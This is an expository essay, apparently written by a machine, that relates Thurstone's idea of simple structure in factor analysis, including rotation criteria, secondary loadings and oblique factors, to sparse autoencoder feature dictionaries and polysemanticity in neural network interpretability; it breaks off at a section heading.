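# Simple structure from factor analysis as a guide for sparse feature dictionaries of neural networks

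## Background: factors, rotation and sparse autoencoders

Factor analysis is a family of statistical methods that explain the correlations among many measured variables by a few unobserved ones. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are neural networks that interpretability researchers train to separate another network's internal activity into parts a person can understand. People who use either method have to decide whether each part should stand for only one thing, or whether allowing small secondary dependences, balanced between positive and negative, would describe the data more faithfully and be just as easy to read.

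In the 1930s and 1940s, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone argued that in a good factor analysis each variable depends on only a few factors, an ideal he called simple structure. The hope that each feature learned by a sparse autoencoder (SAE) will stand for one concept comes close to the strictest form of that ideal.

### The factor model

Suppose a school gives its pupils six tests: vocabulary, reading, spelling, arithmetic, algebra and geometry. Pupils who do well on one of the three verbal tests tend to do well on the other two, and the same is true of the three mathematical tests. A factor analyst explains this pattern by assuming two abilities that nobody has measured directly, one verbal and one numerical. Thurstone (1934) illustrated the method with a similar pair in *The Vectors of Mind*. He noted that the two abilities are not really independent but set this aside, which keeps the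 arithmetic short.

The model itself is a sum. In 1931 Thurstone, in *Multiple Factor Analysis*, had multiplied a pupil's standing in each ability by the weight of that ability in the test, and added up the products:

score on test a = a₁ × verbal ability + a₂ × numerical ability + remainder

The weights a₁ and a₂ are the loadings of test a. Scores and abilities are measured in standard deviations from the average. If vocabulary has a loading of 0.8 on verbal ability and 0 on numerical ability, the model predicts a vocabulary score of 0.8 for a pupil one standard deviation above average in verbal ability, whatever the pupil's numerical ability. The remainder contains whatever is specific to the one test, plus chance errors. Fukasaku, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025) write the model for all tests at once as X = μ + ΛF + ε in *Algebraic Approach for Orthomax Rotations*, where X holds the test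 scores, μ their averages, Λ the table of loadings, F the abilities and ε the remainders.

Nobody can observe F, so the analyst has to check the model against the correlations. If the abilities are uncorrelated with each other, the predicted correlation between tests a and b is

r = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂

If vocabulary has loadings of (0.8, 0) and reading has loadings of (0.7, 0), their correlation r is 0.56. In practice, the analyst starts with the correlations and must find the loadings that reproduce them. With six tests, that means finding twelve loadings from fifteen correlations.

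### Rotation

The trouble is that many different tables of loadings reproduce the same correlations. Take a test with loadings a₁ and a₂ and turn the two factor axes through an angle θ. The test's new loadings are

a₁′ = a₁ cos θ + a₂ sin θ

a₂′ = −a₁ sin θ + a₂ cos θ

At 45 degrees the sine and the cosine are both about 0.71. Here are the six school tests before and after such a turn.

| Test | Verbal | Numerical | After rotation: first factor | After rotation: second factor |
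|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Reading | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 | −0.49 |
| Spelling | 0.6 | 0 | 0.42 | −0.42 |
| Arithmetic | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Algebra | 0 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Geometry | 0 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The predicted correlation between vocabulary and reading is still 0.57 × 0.49 + (−0.57) × (−0.49) = 0.56. The predicted correlation between vocabulary and arithmetic is still zero, because the two products cancel. The pupils' abilities rotate with the axes, so every predicted test score stays the same too. But the interpretation changes from two specialised abilities to one general ability that helps with everything, plus a leaning towards numbers or words. Any other angle would give another account that fits equally well, and the axes need not stay at right angles if the analyst allows the factors to correlate.

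In his 1931 paper, Thurstone pictured each test as a point on the surface of a ball, with the correlation between two tests equal to the cosine of the angle between their points. The correlations fix where the points lie relative to one another but not where to draw the axes through the ball, a choice Thurstone called arbitrary. In his 1933 address, printed the next year as *The Vectors of Mind*, he compared this to physics, where the same acceleration can be described by a single force or by three forces along the x, y and z axes, whichever is convenient. The choice is harmless in physics because nobody claims that the x axis is a real thing, but psychologists who name a factor "verbal ability" usually do mean something like that. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) quotes the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who asked of freely rotating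 factors, "how on Earth can we interpret them?"

### Thurstone's rules

Thurstone proposed choosing, from all the tables that fit equally well, the one with the most zeros. His reason, given in the 1935 book that grew out of the address, was that each factor should represent a "scientifically meaningful category". Zeros help an analyst work out what a factor means. In the school example, if there is such a thing as verbal ability, some tasks should not need it, and the analyst can name the factor by comparing the tasks that need it with those that don't. If all six tests load about equally on a factor, the analyst has no such contrast to use.

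By 1947 he had five rules, which Rohe and Zeng reprint. In plain words:

1. Every test has a zero loading on at least one factor.
2. Every factor has at least as many zero loadings as there are factors.
3. For any two factors, several tests load on one of them and not on the other.
4. When there are four or more factors, a large share of the tests load on neither member of any given pair.
5. For any two factors, only a few tests load on both.

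The second rule follows the modern wording. Thurstone's version also required the tests with zeros to be linearly independent, which Rohe and Zeng point out is impossible for any table. Thurstone proposed the rules as probably enough to make the answer unique but gave no proof, and he relied heavily on plots. In these, he drew the tests as points, with two factors as the axes, and looked for two streaks running out from the centre, a cluster of points near the centre, and very few elsewhere. Measured loadings are never exactly zero, so in practice "zero" in these rules means close to zero.

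The rules allow a test to load on two factors, provided that few tests load on both factors in any given pair. But when there are only two factors, the first rule leaves each test at most one non-zero loading. An example of what Thurstone had in mind therefore needs a third ability, such as spatial ability, and a slightly different set of tests.

| Test | Verbal | Numerical | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
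| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Word problems | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Arithmetic | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Geometry | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Paper folding | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

A word problem takes both reading and calculation, and this table allows it to load on both factors. The strict form of simple structure instead gives every test exactly one non-zero loading, so that the tests fall into separate groups with one factor each. The verbal and numerical loadings of the first six tests, before rotation, have this form. Beauducel (2015), in *Constraints for non-zero secondary loadings in confirmatory factor analysis*, calls it the independent clusters model, and Fukasaku and colleagues call it perfect simple structure. Many psychologists mean this strict form when they speak of simple structure. Revelle and Rocklin, in *Multivariate Behavioral Research*, wanted each item to have a non-zero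 loading on "one and only one" factor. They also called simple structure helpful for interpretation but not necessary, and that qualification is relevant when the same ideal is applied to neural networks.

### Secondary loadings that cancel

The original six tests would also depart from independent clusters if each had a small loading on the ability it was not designed to measure, positive for some tests and negative for others.

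| Test | Verbal | Numerical |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Reading | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Spelling | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Arithmetic | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Algebra | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Geometry | −0.1 | 0.6 |

This table has no zeros, so it breaks Thurstone's first rule in every row. But averaging the three verbal tests cancels out numerical ability, because 0.1 − 0.2 + 0.1 is zero. The average is therefore as clean a measure of verbal ability as it would be under independent clusters, although no single test is. Beauducel calls this pattern buffered simple structure. (His formula weights each secondary loading by the test's main loading, and these numbers also cancel with that weighting.) He thinks it is the more realistic assumption because, in a field with many factors, a test is very unlikely to be wholly unrelated to all but one of them, and small positive and negative loadings should be expected.

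The table with balanced secondary loadings is not a rotation of the strict table. Fukasaku and colleagues prove that a rotation to perfect simple structure exists only if the tests fall into groups whose rows of loadings are parallel within a group and perpendicular between groups. The rows for vocabulary, (0.8, 0.1), and reading, (0.7, −0.2), are neither parallel nor perpendicular, so no such rotation exists. The two tables also imply different correlations between tests. The correlation between vocabulary and algebra is zero under independent clusters, but 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 0.23, with the balanced secondary loadings. Correlations can't be used to choose among rotations of the same table, but they can be evidence for or against the claim that secondary loadings are zero.

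### Superposition

Interpretability researchers also face the problem of choosing axes. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer of the model turns each token into a long list of numbers, its activation vector. In many layers, each number is the output of one neuron. The neurons are therefore the obvious axes for describing the model's activity, but for a long time they looked like poor ones. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and an observer learns rather little from knowing that it is active.

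The leading explanation in 2023 was superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. A space can have only as many mutually perpendicular directions as dimensions, so some of these directions must overlap.

A layer of two neurons can represent three concepts if their directions overlap. Suppose the directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which lie 120 degrees apart. The first neuron changes its output for all three concepts and the second for two, so both are polysemantic. We can read how strongly a concept is present by multiplying the activation by the concept's direction, number by number, and adding the products. When only the first concept is present, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and treating negative readings as zero gives the right answer. When the first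 two are present together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are present, the directions sum to zero, so the layer shows no activation. Overlapping directions therefore cause little trouble as long as the concepts seldom occur together. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about real networks, noting that without high sparsity, interference cancels the gain from overlapping directions.

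A neuron can become polysemantic even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider a model with one binary neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive concepts, each of which determines the next token. If the neuron fires for only the first concept, the model predicts that concept's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens in the remaining cases, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two of the concepts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.7. On this argument, there is no general reason to expect a network that learns to predict text to keep one concept per neuron, even when the concepts never occur together.

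### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the concepts lie along directions that are not the neurons, one can try to learn the directions. An SAE does this with two steps and a loss. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a number for each feature in the dictionary:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

W is a table of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number by zero, so a feature's activation can be zero or positive but never negative. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of the features' directions d₁, d₂ and so on:

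x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The dictionary usually has many more features than the layer has neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. Cunningham and colleagues used the same weight matrix for encoding and decoding because they expected the direction that detects a feature to also be the one that defines it.

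The decoder has the same form as the factor model. The offset b corresponds to the averages, the activations f to the pupils' abilities, the directions to the weights, and the reconstruction error to the remainder. But an SAE has more features than neurons, whereas an analyst of school tests wants fewer factors than tests. This worsens the old problem of having too many good solutions. In the two-neuron example, the vector (1, 0) equals the first direction, but it also equals 1.5 times the first direction plus 0.5 times each of the other two.

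Something has to favour the short answer, and in the 2023 papers it was a penalty in the loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a strength λ that the researcher sets. For (1, 0), the activations sum to 1 in the short answer and 2.5 in the long one, so the penalty favors the short one. Researchers also hold the directions at a fixed length because otherwise, as Cunningham and colleagues note, the SAE could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

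The L1 penalty also shrinks feature activations below their true strength. Suppose an input contains only one feature, of true strength 1, and λ is 0.2. The loss is then (1 − f)² + 0.2f, which is smallest at f = 0.9. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) describes several designs that avoid this shrinkage. TopK drops the penalty, keeps the K largest activations on each input and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature, leaves activations above it unchanged and sets those below it to zero.

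All of these rules limit how many features are active on one input. Thurstone's rules put zeros in the table of loadings instead. In the school example, the SAE's kind of sparsity would mean that each pupil has only a few abilities. The loss also has no term that rewards a feature for matching a concept. Researchers hope that a rarely active feature will also stand for one concept, but they have to check this after training.

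For Cunningham and colleagues, an ideal monosemantic feature activates only on text that corresponds to a single feature of the real world. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, similarly define an interpretable feature as one whose values track the presence or absence of a single concept. Bricken and colleagues made the weaker claim that their dictionary's features were more monosemantic than the neurons, and took no position on whether networks are really made of such features.

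Even the early results included features that responded mainly to one thing and less strongly to others. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 describe each feature from text that activated it, then scored the description by how well a language model could use it to predict the feature's activations on other text. Of the five examples they print, the highest-scoring, at 0.57, is a feature for the number 5 that also activates at low to moderate levels on personal names and some nouns. A factor analyst would recognise this pattern of one main dependence and some smaller ones. One could treat the smaller ones as a defect of the dictionary or as part of an accurate description, and Thurstone's critics raised the same question about mental tests.

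### Sparse autoencoders in 2026

In 2024 Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI trained them on GPT-4, both large commercial models, but disappointing results followed. Peng and colleagues describe two large evaluations in which SAEs did worse than simple baselines. One tested the detection of known concepts, and the other tested both detection and steering a model's output. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then gave SAE research a lower priority. In December 2025 Nanda, Engels and colleagues described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* the team's broader shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on safety. Peng and colleagues argue more narrowly that SAEs, though they may be weak tools for acting on known concepts, are strong at discovering concepts nobody thought to look for.

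Anthropic still uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Its *Circuits Updates* from June 2026 call them a valuable tool and introduce a version that works on averages over whole turns of a conversation. But the company's interpretability team has also built an alternative that describes activations in ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports using it to help audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had moved much of its effort from completely decomposing models into interpretable components to more immediate safety work.

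The interpretability company Goodfire has raised a more basic challenge. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the image model InceptionV1 seemed interpretable, but Cammarata finds that 99 to 100 per cent of them are after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that neurons in language models are also sparse and can be described concisely. Cammarata offers the broader claim, that neural networks are already clean, as a working hypothesis. If it holds up, researchers may not need a learned dictionary to get readable units, but they will still have to decide how much secondary activity to tolerate in a neuron with a single label.

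*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and colleagues, October 2026) compared sparse autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two large embedding models, which turn passages of text into vectors. Many features of the small autoencoders reappeared in all the larger ones.

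## What counts as a loading in a feature dictionary

The six school tests had a single table of loadings, with a row for each test and a column for each ability. A sparse autoencoder has three different tables that could be called loadings. The same dictionary can satisfy Thurstone's rules in one table and break them in another, so the comparison requires choosing a table first.

### Three tables

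The decoder table has a row for each neuron and a column for each feature. Each entry is the amount the feature adds to the neuron's reconstructed output when the feature is active at strength 1. These entries are the algebraic counterpart of the loadings in factor analysis.

The activation table has a row for each input and a column for each feature, and each entry is how active that feature is on that input. In the school example, it corresponds to the list of each pupil's abilities, which factor analysts call factor scores.

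The concept table has a row for each feature and a column for each concept. Each entry measures how closely the feature matches the concept, for instance by the cosine similarity of their directions. Researchers fill in the table after training, if they know the concepts' directions or have labelled examples.

The layer of two neurons and three concepts shows how far the tables can differ. Suppose an SAE has learned the three concept directions exactly. Its decoder table is then:

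| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

Only one of the six entries is zero, and the row for neuron 1 breaks Thurstone's first rule. But on inputs that contain one concept at a time, each row of the activation table has a single non-zero entry, and each feature matches its own concept perfectly. A feature can also fire for two unrelated concepts. If each concept is present in 1 per cent of inputs, the feature is active on at most 2 per cent of them, so the activation table stays sparse even though the feature's row in the concept table has two large entries.

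The hope that each feature will stand for one concept concerns the concept table. In that table, the features take the place of the tests and the concepts take the place of the abilities, whereas in the decoder table the features take the place of the abilities.

### Where each method puts its zeros

Ordinary SAEs have their zeros in the activation table. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for five designs, all of which restrict the activations. Besides the L1 penalty, TopK and JumpReLU, these include Gated SAEs, in which one set of weights determines whether a feature is active and another sets its strength. The fifth design, Batch TopK, keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more features than a simple one. None of the five limits how many neurons a feature writes to. Such a limit would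 make little sense for the many SAEs trained on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of the model adds, because the stream's coordinates are not neurons.

Some methods do make the decoder table sparse. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) factored a table of neuron activations into a decoder table, whose entries may have either sign, and an activation table without negative entries. In each column of the decoder table, they kept a fixed percentage of the entries, those largest in absolute value, and set the rest to zero. They looked for 100 to 400 features, far fewer than the layers have neurons, so their method is also closer to factor analysis than an SAE is. A language model described each feature and wrote sentences with and without the concept. More than three quarters of the features matched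 the sentences with the concept better than those without it.

The result is sparse but does not have perfect simple structure. Shafran and colleagues found that the features for the different weekdays share a core group of neurons and differ in a few neurons of their own. A neuron in the core therefore has non-zero loadings on several features, which perfect simple structure would forbid. *Causal Representation Learning in Temporal Data via Single-Parent Decoding* (2024) uses a machine learning version of perfect simple structure, assuming that each observed variable has one unobserved parent.

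Factor analysts can also look for zeros in the table of scores. Rohe and Zeng analysed a table of 300,000 New York Times articles and the 102,660 words in them, and rotated both the articles' scores and the words' loadings. To recover the articles' factors, they rely on an assumption about the scores. The sparsity of an SAE is closer to this version of factor analysis than to Thurstone's rules for tests.

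No method described so far puts zeros in the concept table, because no concept appears in any of their losses.

### One concept per feature, one feature per concept

A one-to-one match between features and concepts requires two things. Each feature must serve a single concept, so that each row of the concept table has one non-zero entry, and each concept must have a single feature, so that each column has one non-zero entry. The two small dictionaries below each meet only one of these requirements.

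| Dictionary | Feature | Tiger | Car | Boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A | A2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A | A3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A | A4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | B1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | B2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In dictionary A every feature serves one concept, but tigers have two features, A1 and A2. If A1 is active, there is a tiger, but someone who watches only A1 may miss tigers that activate A2. In dictionary B every concept has one feature, but B1 serves both tigers and cars, so an observer who sees it active cannot tell which is present. Both demands fail in an example from *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), where three SAE features cover tigers and one of the three also covers cars.

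Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss*, named the two properties. A code is modular if each dimension carries information about at most one underlying factor, and compact if each factor has only one or a few dimensions. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review, reports that others call compactness "completeness". Ridgeway and Mozer thought that modularity was essential but compactness was not. In their example, a compact code represents the orientation of an object in an image as a single number from 0 to 360 degrees, which puts 359 degrees and 1 degree at opposite ends of the scale. The sine and cosine of the angle keep neighbouring orientations close together but require a second dimension. They also argued that a network trains more easily when it can use redundant dimensions, because many solutions are then equally good.

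Even a large dictionary may have too few features to give each concept its own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built artificial activations from 16,384 known concepts and recommend testing SAEs with 4,096 features on them, because they expect a real model to have more concepts than any SAE has features. If each of those features serves one concept, at least three quarters of the concepts have no feature. To compute a score they call uniqueness, they find the concept that each feature matches best, count the different concepts found, and divide by the number of features. The score would be close to zero for a dictionary of 4,096 copies of the same perfectly monosemantic feature. Features can also be redundant when the concepts come from human labels, and Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*,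 let several features jointly match one label.

Simple structure requires modularity but not one feature per concept. Under independent clusters, each test depends on one ability, but several tests measure each ability, and an analyst would be unhappy with an ability that only one test measured. Dictionary A meets that standard. Buffered simple structure needs several features per concept, because its secondary loadings cancel within a group of features that share a main concept. If tigers have only one feature, the group has no other feature to offset a loading of 0.2 on cars. Requiring one feature per concept therefore rules out balanced secondary loadings.

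### What carries over from factor analysis

Both models use a weighted sum, and in both the scale and order of the factors are arbitrary. Doubling a factor's loadings and halving its scores, for example, leaves the sum unchanged. In factor analysis the sign is arbitrary too, so an analyst can turn "verbal ability" into "lack of verbal ability" by flipping the sign of every loading and score for that factor. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) calls an SAE nearly identifiable if separate training runs give almost the same directions and activations, apart from order and sign. In a standard SAE the sign is fixed, because activations cannot be negative.

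The most obvious difference is the number of features. Barez and colleagues report dictionaries with 2 to 16 times as many features as the activation has numbers, depending on the layer. Once a factor analyst has fixed the loadings of two factors, a pupil's six test scores largely determine the best-fitting values for the two abilities. In an SAE, several sets of feature activations can fit even after the dictionary is fixed, as the two ways of rebuilding (1, 0) showed, so sparsity has to determine the activations as well as the directions.

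The SAE also learns its directions and its zeros in one step. A factor analyst can fit the model first and rotate it later without changing the fit, but an SAE trades off sparsity against reconstruction throughout training. A researcher also can't freely rotate the finished dictionary. Rotating two features by 45 degrees can change their activations from (1, 0) to (0.71, −0.71). Both features are then active instead of one, and the second has a negative activation, which a ReLU encoder can't produce.

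Factor analysts also have one-step methods, which weakens this contrast. *Rotation to Sparse Loadings using L^p Losses and Related Inference Problems* (2022) distinguishes rotation from regularised estimation, which fits the model and makes the loadings sparse at the same time. Interpretability researchers also have a method that is much closer to rotation, called independent component analysis (ICA). It looks for statistically independent directions without an oversized dictionary. *ICA Lens* (2026) applies it to language models as a lightweight alternative to SAEs.

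Signs matter more for secondary loadings. A pupil with below-average verbal ability can have a negative score, but a feature in a ReLU or TopK SAE cannot have a negative activation. Nelson and colleagues cite evidence that trained dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions as a result, and *AbsTopK* (2025) allows negative activations to avoid this. The restriction in ReLU and TopK SAEs applies only to the activation table. Entries in the decoder and concept tables can still be negative, so features can have secondary loadings of both signs.

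Loadings of opposite sign can cancel in the decoder, but ReLU can prevent this in the encoder. Take two features whose main concept is tigers, with loadings of 0.2 and −0.2 on cars. If an input contains only a car at strength 1, and the encoder multiplies it by these directions, the results are 0.2 and −0.2, which average to zero. ReLU then sets the negative result to zero, which raises the average to 0.1 unless a threshold removes the small positive result too. In the decoder, when a tiger activates both features equally, the car parts of their directions add up to zero in the reconstructed vector.

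Finally, SAE features come without wording that shows what they measure, so the researcher has to assign each one to a concept after training, usually the concept it matches best. A psychologist who writes a vocabulary test intends it to measure verbal ability and can specify this before seeing any data, and even an analyst with no prior theory can read the questions. Until the SAE features have been assigned to concepts, there are no groups within which secondary loadings could balance.

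### A measure of polysemanticity

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, propose a number for how far a dictionary departs from one concept per feature:

P = average over features of (1 − largest squared cosine with any concept)

P is zero when every feature points along a single concept, and it cannot exceed 1. A feature with cosines of 0.95, 0.22 and −0.22 contributes 1 − 0.95², or about 0.10. A feature halfway between two perpendicular concepts has a cosine of 0.71 with each and contributes 0.5. A feature has one direction for reading concepts in the encoder and another for writing them in the decoder, so Mencattini and colleagues also compute P separately for the encoder and decoder and add the two values.

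If the concepts are perpendicular and the feature contains nothing else, the squared cosines add up to 1. The feature's contribution to P then equals the sum of its squared secondary loadings, here 0.22² + 0.22², which is again about 0.10. One secondary loading of 0.31 would give the same figure. A feature with a cosine of 0.95 with tigers would also give it if the rest of the feature matched no concept, although that is misfit and not a secondary loading. P does handle overlapping concepts sensibly. In the two-neuron layer, the concept directions overlap, so feature 1 has cosines of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, but P still counts it as monosemantic.

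What P leaves out is the sign. Compare two pairs of features that both mainly represent tigers.

| Pair | Feature | Tiger | Car | Boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | First | 0.95 | 0.22 | −0.22 |
| Balanced | Second | 0.95 | −0.22 | 0.22 |
| Unbalanced | First | 0.95 | 0.22 | −0.22 |
| Unbalanced | Second | 0.95 | 0.22 | −0.22 |

P is about 0.10 for both pairs, but the average of the balanced pair points exactly towards tigers, while the average of the unbalanced pair is no purer than either feature alone. The older modularity score of Ridgeway and Mozer also misses this difference, because it uses mutual information, which is never negative. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso likewise ignore signs when they pair features with concepts. To find out whether secondary loadings balance, a researcher has to check the concept table itself.

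P also depends on the list of concepts. Mencattini and colleagues use it to show how monosemanticity trades off against sparsity and reconstruction, but they work with concepts they defined themselves and acknowledge that nobody can compute P directly for a real model. Adding concepts to the list can lower P but never raise it, since each one gives every feature another chance of a close match. The feature halfway between tigers and cars contributes 0.5, but it contributes nothing once the list includes a concept with exactly the same direction. Zhang and colleagues accept this consequence and treat polysemanticity as relative to human vocabulary, since the set of inputs that activates a feature is itself a concept, whether or not people have a word for it.

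## The historical record: how factor analysts pursued simple structure

Thurstone's version of simple structure let a test depend on more than one factor, but most later methods aimed at independent clusters, in large part because of what computers could calculate.

### Rotation by hand and the box problem

Until the 1950s, analysts rotated by hand. They plotted the tests against two factors at a time, turned the axes to bring more points close to them, and went on to the next pair. Browne (2001), in *An Overview of Analytic Rotation in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, reports that the work took weeks or even months and that analysts could draw on background knowledge about the tests at each step. Using this knowledge helped, but it also made the outcome partly a matter of judgement. Thurstone (1954), in *An analytical method for simple structure*, still called the graphical methods the most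 dependable, though he admitted that many otherwise competent students could not master them.

Thurstone tried his method on data with a known answer. He invented a set of boxes and computed other quantities from each box's height, length and width, such as height times length. An analyst who sees only the correlations among these quantities should recover three factors that match the three dimensions. The unrotated factors do not match these dimensions. *Rotation for Simple Loadings* (Jennrich and Sampson, 1966) reanalysed a version with 20 variables. Every variable loads between 0.63 and 0.97 on the first unrotated factor, so that factor looks like a measure of overall size.

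Thurstone's hand rotation also recovered the three dimensions from a second version with 26 variables. The loadings below come from a computed rotation that Browne found very close to Thurstone's.

| Variable | Height factor | Length factor | Width factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0.99 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Height × length | 0.64 | 0.64 | −0.01 |
| Length ÷ width | −0.01 | 0.85 | −0.80 |
| Height × length × width | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

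Only three of the 26 variables depend on a single dimension. Another 21 depend on two, and the last two depend on all three, which breaks the first of Thurstone's rules. The right factors could therefore be recovered even when the variables were far from forming independent clusters.

This is rather weak evidence for the method. The box data contain almost no measurement error, and Thurstone knew what he was looking for. *Evaluation of factor analytic research procedures by means of simulated correlation matrices* groups the box problem with two later exercises of the same kind, on balls and on cups of coffee, and points out that each is a single demonstration.

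### Criteria a computer could optimise

In 1953 the psychologist John Carroll replaced the plots with a number to minimise:

Q = sum over all tests of (a₁²a₂² + a₁²a₃² + a₂²a₃² + …)

Here a₁, a₂ and a₃ are one test's loadings on the first three factors, and the sum in brackets runs over every pair of factors. A test with only one non-zero loading adds nothing to Q. For the six school tests, Q is 0 under independent clusters and 0.39 after the 45-degree rotation.

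For the school table with balanced secondary loadings, Q is 0.06. It would also be 0.06 if all those loadings were positive and nothing cancelled, because squaring removes the signs. The later criteria described below also use squares or absolute values, so finding secondary loadings that balance can't improve an analyst's score on any of them.

Q has another weakness, which is that it also equals zero when every test loads on the same single factor. Three other teams proposed criteria at about the same time that turned out to be equivalent to Carroll's for uncorrelated factors, and analysts call the shared method quartimax. As Kiers (2016) recounts in comments on a classic paper by Henry Kaiser, Kaiser objected that quartimax simplifies the rows of the table and ignores the columns, so it often produces a general factor. Kaiser's own criterion, varimax (1958), looks at the columns:

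V = sum over factors of [average of a⁴ − (average of a²)²]

The averages run over the tests, and a is a test's loading on the factor. V is the sum of the variances of the squared loadings in each column, and the analyst tries to maximize it. A column with a few large loadings and many near zero has a high variance. In the school example, V is 0.14 under independent clusters and 0.007 after the 45-degree turn. Kaiser also rescaled the loadings so that every test had equal influence. Otherwise, a test whose squared loadings add up to 0.6 would count about four times as much as one whose squared loadings add up to 0.3.

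Varimax became the standard method, and Browne reports that it still predominated in leading psychology journals at the end of the 1990s. It worked well for independent clusters, and its results were easy to read. Browne thinks analysts therefore made little effort to find the more complex patterns that Thurstone had considered realistic.

The rotation criteria also favoured independent clusters, in which each test loads on only one factor. If some rotation produces independent clusters, that rotation maximises varimax, quartimax and every other criterion in their family. Fukasaku and colleagues prove that this is not guaranteed for a loading table that meets only Thurstone's looser rules. In their simulations, quartimax unexpectedly gave more interpretable results than varimax. By 1974 Kaiser was describing one non-zero loading per test as the ideal on which "most investigators would agree"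 (quoted in comments from the Psychometric Society, 2016).

### Factors that correlate

Thurstone had preferred to let factors correlate, since verbal and numerical ability probably do. Rotation of this kind is called oblique, because the axes no longer have to stay at right angles, and it can turn some tables with secondary loadings into independent clusters. Take four tests:

| Test | Verbal | Numerical |
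|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Reading | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Arithmetic | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Algebra | 0.15 | 0.6 |

No pair of perpendicular axes gives each of these tests a single nonzero loading. But vocabulary and reading lie in exactly the same direction, as do arithmetic and algebra, so an analyst can run one axis through each pair. Vocabulary then has a loading of 0.82 on the first factor and zero on the second, and the two factors correlate at 0.47. The predicted correlations between tests stay the same.

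This works because the secondary loadings all have the same sign and are proportional to the main ones. Balanced secondary loadings, such as 0.1, −0.2 and 0.1 for the three verbal tests, put the tests on both sides of the axis, so no single axis can pass through all of them. An analyst who allows correlated factors can therefore absorb secondary loadings that all have the same sign, but not the balanced ones in buffered simple structure.

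The first computer programs for oblique rotation often failed. They simplified the tests' correlations with a set of auxiliary axes, each at right angles to all the factors but one, rather than the loadings themselves. Analysts had worked this way by hand without trouble, because the zeros fall in the same places in both sets of numbers. On a computer, though, the factors tended to merge, with their correlation approaching 1 as the calculation went on. Jennrich and Sampson called this "rotating to singularity". One proposed remedy was to cap the correlations between factors, but that could stop the program from reaching independent clusters even where they existed.

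Jennrich and Sampson solved the problem by applying Carroll's Q to the loadings themselves, a method now known as direct quartimin. Unlike correlations, which cannot exceed 1, loadings can grow without limit as factors merge. If two factors correlate at 0.99, a test that depends on the small difference between them may have loadings of 5.7 and −5.7, which alone add about 1,000 to Q. Jennrich and Sampson proved that Q goes to infinity as the factors become indistinguishable, so a collapsed solution cannot be the minimum. They had no proof that their program would always find the minimum, and said that no common method had such a proof. On the 20-variable box problem, the program's solution was close to Thurstone's graphical one.

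### Complex variables defeat the standard methods

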